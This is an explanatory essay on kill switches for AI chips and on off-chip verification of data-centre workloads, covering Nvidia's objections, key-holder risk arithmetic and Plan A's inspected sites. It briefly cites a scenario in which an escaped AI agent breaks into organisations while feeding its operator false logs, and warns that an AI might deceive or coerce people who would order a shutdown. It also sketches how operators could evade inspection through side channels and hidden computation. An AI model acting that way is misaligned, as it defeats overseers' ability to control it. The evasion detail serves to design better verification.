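Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, set out the case against them in August 2025. Reber was writing about controls that "can remotely disable GPUs without user knowledge and consent". Put step by step, the argument is:

1. A control wired into a chip is a single point of failure, because one weakness in it can shut the chip down whatever other protections the owner has added.
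2. The owner can neither repair the control nor refuse it.
3. Hackers and hostile governments will find it and use it.
4. Customers who know or suspect that it is there will stop trusting American chips and buy others.

Reber concludes that governments should not ask for a kill switch, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. CT scanners and air-traffic radar also use Nvidia's GPUs, so a wrongful shutdown could be dangerous as well as expensive.

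Some of the argument's appeal comes from the idea of a secret switch. The CAIS Action Fund defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access to a system and a kill switch as a means of deactivating a chip remotely, so a chip could have either one without the other. A compute licence with published terms would stop a chip when the licence expired, but the customer would know this before buying. Hardly anyone in this dispute defends secret backdoors, so the argument's premises need testing against a publicly known switch.

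The first premise is half right. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading the check over thousands of separate circuits in each chip, so that no single circuit determines whether the chip runs. But all those circuits would need licences from the same authoriser. If its service broke down for longer than the licences lasted, every chip it covered would stop, even without an attack. Backup signing centres would make that less likely, but would also give a thief more places to steal the signing key from.

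### Repair and refusal

The second premise is true of a switch made of fixed circuits, but mostly false of one in firmware, which Nvidia could repair with an update. However, a firmware switch is also easier to remove, so a government would struggle to get a switch that is both easy to repair and hard to remove.

An owner's refusal to accept a kill switch is harder to design around. Reber accepts features that find or wipe a lost phone because they are optional and the user controls them. These features work because the phone's owner wants them to. The owner of a smuggled GPU would turn such a feature off, so a switch meant to stop smugglers has to be beyond the owner's control. Honest owners would lose the same control, and better engineering could not return it to them without also returning it to smugglers.

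Customers already depend on Nvidia more than Reber's argument suggests. An H100 normally starts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so Nvidia could sign an update that stopped the chip. Owners are protected because they can refuse to install it. An expiring licence would remove that protection, because an owner who declined the next licence could no longer use the chip.

### What could an attacker do with the key?

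The third premise applies much better to some switches than to others. If chips stopped when they received a signed "off" message, anyone who stole the signing key could shut down every chip that accepted it, which would be what Reber calls "a gift to hackers".

A dead man's switch stops a chip unless it keeps receiving licences to run. A thief who stole the key for issuing licences could keep chips running, but could not use the key to stop anyone's chips. To do that, an attacker would have to block the real licences. If licences lasted a week, the attacker might have to keep this up for days while the operators tried to restore the service. Neither side seems to have made this point, although it answers much of the worry about sabotage.

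### The Clipper Chip

Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the NSA developed and the Clinton administration introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications, but the government kept a way to read them. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the administration asked manufacturers to adopt the chip voluntarily, at $16 to $26 each, and that very few besides AT&T did. In 1994 a research paper showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The project ended in 1996.

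This is fair evidence that buyers avoid chips with government controls when they have a choice. It is weaker evidence about security, because Clipper gave the government access to private messages, while a kill switch doesn't have to read any data. The CAIS Action Fund lists three differences between Clipper and a location check: the check needs no new hardware, it cannot read data, and companies would run it openly. Of these, only the second would necessarily be true of a kill switch wired into the chip and controlled by a government.

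The flaw that researchers found in the Clipper chip in 1994 also differs from the danger Reber describes, because it let users escape the government's control, whereas Reber fears that outsiders will take over that control. Supporters of kill switches should worry about the Clipper flaw, since they too need a control that works even when the user resists it.

A better example for Reber is Dual EC, a cryptographic component that the NSA promoted. Leaks in 2013 revealed that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million to include it in its products. According to CPO Magazine, malicious code found in firewalls in 2015 indicated that hackers, possibly with Chinese government support, had exploited this government backdoor. But the backdoor was secret and gave access to data, so it is weaker evidence about a published switch that can only stop a chip.

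### Would customers leave?

Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, argues in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that mandatory tracking alone would let Chinese companies advertise their products as tracking-free. He says foreign governments' current worries about American technology are unfounded, but expects them to affect purchases anyway. A remote kill switch would presumably worry those governments more.

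The machines that make chips are a counterexample. *Building the Pause Button*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, notes that lithography machines already have remote kill switches, mostly in case someone invades Taiwan. Chipmakers still pay about $200 million for each machine. However, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, so its customers can't buy them elsewhere. Nvidia's customers have more choice if they will accept slower chips.

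China's reaction to the H20 shows that an allegation can cause suspicion even without public evidence. Nvidia designed the chip for Chinese buyers to comply with US export controls. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia in 2025 and demanded documents about the chip's alleged tracking and shutdown features. It attributed the allegation to unnamed American security experts. CPO Magazine found no public evidence of such features, and both Reber and an Nvidia spokesperson denied that they existed.

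Nvidia had to defend itself in a market worth billions of dollars a quarter, even though no law required a kill switch and nobody had shown that the H20 contained one. This supports the premise that customers care about kill switches, though China had other reasons to be wary of an American supplier. It also suggests that refusing to build a switch earns little trust, since outsiders could at least inspect a published design but cannot easily check a denial about unpublished firmware.

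### The Chip Security Act's disclaimer

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the bill does not require what Reber opposes. The CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause that bars interpreting the bill as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The fund concludes that the bill "explicitly forbids" these mechanisms.

That overstates what the clause does. It would stop officials from treating the bill as a mandate for kill switches, but the quoted words would not stop a chipmaker from adding one or Congress from requiring one in another law. Representative Foster's planned bill, which would require a licence before a GPU could operate, could be such a law. Reber's argument is therefore a poor objection to location checks, which cannot stop a chip from working, but a much better one to Foster's bill.

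### A switch in a rival's hands

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026 and usually known as Plan A, proposes going much further and giving a kill switch to a rival government. It is a scenario meant to recommend a policy, not to predict what will happen. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down AI development, delaying superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any person, until 2040. Each country can check what the other's data centres are doing. The data centres' chips would eventually have cryptographic software that let either government halt their work at any time. Until that software was ready, the two governments would use cruder kill switches.

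The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine. Either country could destroy the other's computing power, but would have to expect to lose its own. This is meant to make abandoning the deal less attractive. Both countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed without such a switch, they could resume the race with far more computing power than before.

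Several critics called the plan's chip rules Orwellian. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text (*Introducing Plan A*), answered them in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares the rules to American controls on potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and the rules hardly affect people who have nothing to do with it. He argues that AI chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and their owners are bigger.

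Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of US industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th. The plan might add a few per cent to prices, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year. Laptops and phones would not need a licence. Alexander points out that the Trump administration introduced rules in January 2026 that made chipmakers check the identity of their customers and their customers' customers, and that hardly anyone called those rules dystopian.

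Plan A's defenders concede that it would reduce freedom in some ways. It would ban the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and might temporarily tax consumer hardware if enough were produced to be useful for training AI.

The medicine example is a good reply to people who think registering and inspecting chip factories amounts to a surveillance state, but it does not address misuse of the halt power. A drug regulator can close a factory, but neither it nor a foreign government can make every tablet in the country stop working. Alexander admits that the medicine rules cause missed prescriptions and "occasional crippling shortages". These are the example's closest parallel to a wrongful shutdown, but a halt to every AI data centre would affect many more people at once.

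Alexander also worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power without the parts that spread it. This worry is about the open-weight ban, but it applies just as well to the kill switch.

### Using the switch for something else

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* takes up misuse, objecting that Plan A has no procedure for settling a disagreement before someone halts the chips. In one episode of the scenario, American regulators want to ban a promising technique that Chinese regulators think is fine. The two countries' leaders bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree.

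The author also thinks a government might use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on GPUs than America's, China might gain by shutting down both countries' chips. An unstable leader might trigger a shutdown for no good reason.

There is also no clear alarm for a dangerous AI project. Radar can detect nuclear missiles after launch, and each side knows that the other has radar, but evidence of a dangerous AI project might consist of experts disagreeing about some test results. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that leaving valuable data centres exposed could tempt a country to strike first, seize them, or destroy them during a false alarm.

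A member of the Plan A team replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better structure. The member also argued that even muddling through, with open research and the threat of mutual shutdown, would be significantly better than the status quo. That may well be true if the alternative is an uncontrolled race. The critic answers that an official in Beijing or Washington would weigh the definite new danger of a rival with a kill switch against an AI danger that still seemed uncertain.

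### Who should hold the keys?

Someone might use a kill switch on chips that should keep running, or fail to use it on chips that should be stopped. Adding a second key holder makes one of these mistakes less likely and the other more likely.

Plan A is meant to let either country halt a chip. With a dead man's switch, engineers would have to make the chip require signatures from both governments to keep running, so that either could stop it by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, the chip would stop only if both governments refused.

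Suppose each key holder has a 2% chance each year of trying to stop the chips wrongly, whether through error, malice or a break-in. Suppose each also has a 30% chance of failing to act in a real emergency, and that their mistakes are independent. If either of two holders can stop the chips, the risks are:

Wrongful shutdown: 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

No shutdown in an emergency: 0.3² = 9%

| Who can stop the chip | Permission it needs to run | Wrongful shutdown in a year | No shutdown in an emergency |
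| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One holder | From that holder | 2% | 30% |
| Either of two | From both | 4% | 9% |
| Both together | From either | 0.04% | 51% |
| Any two of three | From any two | 0.1% | 22% |

These percentages are invented, but one result does not depend on them. If the two holders are equally reliable and independent, a single holder's risks are exactly halfway between those of the two shared arrangements. So whichever mistake is more worrying, one of the shared arrangements is at least as good as a single holder.

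The choice between them depends on how likely an emergency is and how much worse it would be to miss one than to shut the chips down wrongly. If the chance of an emergency is 1% a year, letting either holder stop the chips is better when a missed emergency would be more than about nine times as bad as a wrongful shutdown. If the chance is one in 10,000, a missed emergency would have to be more than 900 times as bad. People who expect AI to threaten human survival will accept that a missed emergency could be that much worse far more readily than people who mainly worry about governments abusing their power.

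Giving a single American regulator control of the switch would be the simplest arrangement, but foreign customers would have to trust the regulator not to use it in a trade dispute. The regulator might also fail to act. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that US officials had no quick, lawful way to cut the electricity to an escaped AI system. On-site backup power also kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. A switch in the chips would work even with backup power on, but someone would still have to decide to use it. In that report's example, an AI agent breaks into a few hundred organisations over several weeks while giving its operator false logs.

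Letting either of two rivals stop the chips protects best against inaction, provided that neither can block the other. But the risk of a wrongful shutdown may be far higher than 2% for a rival that stands to gain from one. If one country's risk were 10% and the other's stayed at 2%, the combined risk would be about 12%. The threat of retaliation should reduce the temptation to misuse the switch, but it also means that one country's mistake could shut down both countries' data centres.

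Requiring both governments to act together to shut off chips almost removes the risk that one of them will abuse the switch. But it also lets each government protect its own dangerous project by continuing to sign licences, which makes it a poor way to enforce a deal between rivals. It could work better inside one country, with a regulator and a court sharing control of the switch, if the court could act fast enough.

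All these figures are worse if the holders make the same mistakes. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable AI system might deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown. If the same false evidence always misled every holder, adding more holders would not help, and every row of the table would be 2% and 30%.

Requiring any two of three holders to act is better than a single holder on both measures if the holders' mistakes are reasonably independent. Choosing the third holder is difficult. The critic of Plan A doubts that either the United States or China would be happy to give another country the deciding vote.

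## Moving the checks outside the AI chip

A government that could halt a rival's data centres, as Plan A proposes, would first want to know what they were doing. Early proposals relied on the AI chips to report this. Many proponents now want to attach recording devices to the cables around the chips and check the recordings on a separate computer. An owner who defeated the chip's security would then gain much less, because the inspector would not rely on anything the chip had signed.

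Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that participants in a two-day workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on a basic version, in which the operator of a data centre declares its jobs and an inspector checks the declarations. The inspector would use devices added to the existing building and a cluster of computers that can send out very little data.

### Six layers

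In their 2025 report, Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's task into four claims to check:

1. The operator has described its jobs accurately.
2. Those jobs comply with the rules.
3. The declared chips have done no other large jobs.
4. The operator has no undeclared chips that could do a large job.

A cheat would lie about whichever claim the inspectors are least likely to disprove. For example, they would build a secret data centre if the inspectors had only a 20% chance of finding it but a 95% chance of exposing a lie about any of the first three claims.

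The report proposes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four claims.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in the AI chip | Signed records of each job | Flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture |
| Network taps | Copies of data travelling between chips | The best positions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical readings | Imprecise, and needs trusted computers to re-run jobs |
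| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A cheat may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers from staff | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Only the first layer depends on the AI chip's security. Three of the others rely on people and need no new technology, so states could use them soonest. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Any of these people might reveal a violation, though Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

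### Re-running part of a job

A power probe can confirm that the chemistry company is fine-tuning a model, but not that its papers are about fertiliser. Re-running the job could test that too. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 design for existing data centres, combines network taps with re-running. Applied to the company's job, the check would go roughly like this:

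1. The company declares its program, its starting weights and its papers. It divides the training into 1,000 segments and sends the model's weights to storage after each one.
2. A tap on the cable copies everything that enters or leaves the server. It signs a hash of the data and gives the inspector only the hash, while the company keeps the data.
3. After the training, the inspector picks ten segments at random. The company has to produce the data for those segments, and the hashes would expose any changes.
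4. The data goes to a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have helped to secure.
5. The cluster loads the weights from the start of each segment, repeats the training with the declared papers, and compares the result with the weights the company saved.
6. The cluster sends out only a short answer in an agreed format, such as "match".

The company must commit to its records before it learns which ones the inspector will choose. If it secretly used papers about nerve agents in 300 of the 1,000 segments, the inspector would miss all of them only about 3% of the time. If it used them in ten segments, the inspector would miss all ten about 90% of the time. Like inspections of sealed devices, sampling works best against large violations. Baker and colleagues' scheme is not designed for a job this small.

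The trusted cluster has the papers as text, so software there could search them for mentions of nerve agents, which a power probe or a FLOP counter can't do. This would close much of the semantic gap for training data. Somebody still has to decide what the software should look for, and a search for dangerous chemistry is much easier to write than a test for whether a model will be honest.

A match is not conclusive. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might construct false records that appear to reproduce correctly, and that catching these would need further tests. A server could also train a second model without sending anything out, so the tap would not detect it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore also proposes accounting for the chips' total work and wiping their memory so that hidden results cannot build up.

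### Tapping every cable

Much of the equipment for a tap is already on sale. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya points to passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre so that a recorder gets a copy of the traffic. Stock exchanges use programmable chips that can read and timestamp traffic at 800 gigabits a second or more, and similar chips could hash it just as fast. It is still uncertain whether splitters would work on the links between AI chips.

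The taps also have to cover nearly everything, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). For example, an operator might send information through the timing of messages without changing their contents. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway device at the edge of the data centre to remove such signals and any data hidden in the headers of network messages. This is meant to keep the results of secret work from leaving through the cables, so an operator might still do the work but would struggle to use the results elsewhere.

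A tap between chips is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can encrypt traffic between themselves to protect customers, so an inspector might have to ask the operator to turn off that protection or hand over the keys.

A cruder option is to limit how much data the cables can carry. When chips in different racks train a model together, they have to exchange updates to its weights, whereas a rack that answers questions mostly sends text. Suppose the model has a trillion weights and each update takes one byte per weight. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update would take:

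10^12 / 10^7 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

The same connection could carry millions of words a second. MIRI's experiments in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* support the idea that such limits affect training much more than inference. But developers can compress training updates and send them less often, and Baker and colleagues note that training spread over many smaller clusters is becoming more successful. The limit would have to tighten as those methods improved.

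### When an honest re-run does not match

Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the other 0.4, and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

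A GPU divides a large sum among many small processors, and the order of the additions, which can slightly change the result, may depend on what else the GPU is doing. In a language model, a tiny difference can change which of two words with almost equal scores comes next, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different. During training, the differences can grow with each step, so short segments are easier to compare than long ones.

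Software can keep the additions in a fixed order, but this usually slows the computation. The inspector could instead accept small differences, but a dishonest operator could exploit them to smuggle out data. Suppose two words nearly tie once in every 100 words, the inspector accepts either, and the data centre produces a billion words a day. The operator could hide one bit in each choice, or about 1.25 megabytes a day. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model this way would take more than 2,000 years, but a description of a new training method might take less than a day.

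Cryptography might eventually remove the need to re-run answers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a company commits to a model in advance and then proves that this model produced each response. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats such proofs as a fallback until they mature. The proofs would show which model answered a question, but the inspector would still have to account for whatever else the chips did.

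### Operations that count twice

An inspector can look for undeclared work by estimating how much computation the chips did and subtracting what the declared jobs used. Duplicated operations make this subtraction harder. Baker and colleagues would also look for jobs that run unnecessarily slowly and for chips that use more power than their declared work needs.

Developers who are short of memory often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation and a backward pass takes two, repeating the forward pass raises the total from three units to four. A company could declare that it was repeating the forward pass but store the results instead. This would free a quarter of its computing capacity for secret work, while its power use still roughly matched its declaration. On 100,000 H100s, running at the 40% of peak speed assumed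 earlier, that quarter could perform 10^26 FLOP in about four months.

An inspector could catch this by working out how efficiently the job should run on that cluster. If a company repeated calculations when it had plenty of memory, the inspector could ask it to explain why. Baker and colleagues list this kind of modelling as an open research problem, and the estimates would need updating whenever developers changed their methods.

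Sensors depend on software in another way, because someone has to teach the detector what permitted work looks like. Kimpson found that some mistakes in the reference recordings are easy to notice. When the recordings left out idle GPUs, the detector raised an alarm 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle. But there was no such warning when the recordings contained hidden training.

### Backdoors in the checking equipment

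Moving the checks off the AI chip adds new devices that need protection. An operator could tamper with a tap to leave out some of the traffic. An inspector could build a tap that steals secrets or sabotages the data centre. Baker and colleagues would guard against both with simple, open designs and scans of the finished devices, much as FlexHEG does. They would also keep the devices off the internet, so that nobody could easily send them all a command to fail at once.

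The trusted cluster is harder to secure because it contains powerful computers and receives the operator's most valuable data. Baker and colleagues would have the inspector supply and run the machines, while the operator controls an outer room around them, blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave, and limits how much data comes out.

If this cluster used the same model of chip as the operator, it would reproduce the operator's calculations most closely, but its chips might contain the same backdoor. A different chip that the inspector trusts would need converted software and might round its results differently. The inspector could also use trusted hardware to imitate the operator's chip exactly, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computation as the original. At that rate, a trusted computer as fast as the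 original chip would need almost three hours to imitate one second of the chip's work.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* tries to avoid any digital device that both sides must trust. The only shared parts would be simple analogue components that people can inspect, such as an optical splitter. Each side could connect its own recorder to the splitter and compare hashes with the other. The trusted cluster would use several different computers to repeat the calculations. This is a good way to deal with backdoors because a disagreement would show that something was wrong, though not which side was responsible.

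### Millions of chips already sold

The main reason to move the checks off the chip is that companies already own millions of AI chips without the features that on-chip checks would need. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that shipments of Nvidia's H100 alone reached 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty on AI, warns that current technology probably has flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring. A treaty that relied on new chips would have to wait for them to replace the old ones, or leave the old ones unmonitored.

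The table compares published estimates. The dates assume that work starts in January 2027.

| Approach | Estimated time | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New features in AI chips (the estimate Ansari adopted) | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread | Mid-2032 to the start of 2035 |
| A FlexHEG added to existing servers (Petrie and Aarne) | 2 to 4 years, if it proves easy to integrate | 2029 to 2031 |
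| Plan A's monitoring equipment (*Introducing Plan A*) | 1 to 2 years until it is ready | 2028 to 2029 |
| Physical inspections | Could begin immediately, with access | 2027 |

The last estimate comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The figures are not perfectly comparable, because Plan A's figure covers getting the technology ready but not installing it everywhere. Baker and colleagues think the most precise results might require a separate sensor or tap for every data-centre AI chip. One per server rack would be much easier to install but would make it easier to hide a job.

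Retrofits are therefore faster but less precise. Baker and colleagues think retrofits suit the early years of an agreement, when a cheater would need a lot of computation to do anything dangerous. As better algorithms reduced that amount, inspectors would need to catch smaller violations. By then, chips with stronger built-in security might be ready.

### Plan A's inspected sites

Plan A is the most developed 2026 scheme that relies on checks of this kind. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes three steps. The United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips by sending inspectors to the few companies that design and make them. They would then trace existing chips by checking customer records and looking for large data centres. Finally, they would move the chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each country's auditors could inspect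 the other's monitoring equipment.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the untraced 1.5% would still equal 300,000 H100s. A government that gathered them in one place could reach 10^26 FLOP in about ten days. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That calculation depends on a forecast of how quickly algorithms will improve, which chip inspectors can't verify.

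Ordinary computers seem a smaller worry. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on phones and personal computers would take 5% to 10% of the world's supply, which would be very hard to arrange in secret.

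Plan A would first verify that chips inside the whitesites were running only approved models, and would add checks on training later. Inference is easier to re-run than training because the model's weights stay fixed. But a deal that could verify only inference would have to stop training altogether. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the effort into this first stage, because checks on training would let some training continue within agreed limits.

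Much of the equipment does not exist yet. Friedman reports that Plan A's own verification supplement describes core work on physical inspection, side channels, the integrity of reports and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Amodo Design, a company building prototypes for the plan, graded the 17 pieces of engineering work that taps and re-running require. *Fides*, an open-source test version of a tap, summarises the grades as four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. (These add up to 18, so one piece of work may have two grades.)

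Pilot projects are beginning to test the parts together. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot with taps and re-running on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out tests on two servers with eight H100s each. An independent team would choose the attacks, and the results would be public even if the system failed. These are the right tests, but Lucid's would cover only 16 GPUs, far fewer than a cluster of 100,000. Alexander, who has recommended grants for this work, expects the technology to be ready in one or two years, which looks optimistic because so much of the work hasn't started.

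### What the two sides would still have to trust

Alexander describes the deal as "trustless", meaning it should work even if each country expects the other to try its hardest to cheat. Friedman calls this a category error, because the countries would still have to trust the initial declarations of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules for classifying jobs, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. Each would also have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying.

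The off-chip designs address part of this. An inspector can test a declaration by re-running the job, and two recorders on the same cable reduce the need to trust either one. Plan A would also make AI research public, so spies would have fewer algorithms to steal, though they could still learn about military work. But no device can decide whether an ambiguous job counts as training or whether a mismatch is serious enough to end a treaty. Friedman is right that people would have to settle those questions and might disagree.

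Friedman's deeper objection is that monitoring can help show whether a country has broken an agreement but cannot give it a reason to stay in. *Introducing Plan A* argues that China would accept because it shares the fear of moving too fast and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Friedman replies that Washington would refuse an enforced tie. According to Friedman, Plan A's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Better taps would help prevent a collapse caused by suspicion of cheating, but not one caused by a country deciding that it could do better alone.

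Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. That fits with *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford, which found that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware. An agreement to declare large data centres and admit inspectors, for example, would need no new chips or taps. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons, to be much harder to verify, because states would be reluctant to let anyone examine them.

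Existing methods are much less suited to checking activity inside a busy data centre. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed shut. Taps and re-running would let data centres reopen for permitted work. Hospitals and businesses that depend on AI would then have less reason to oppose a pause, so the equipment could make a treaty easier to agree as well as to enforce.
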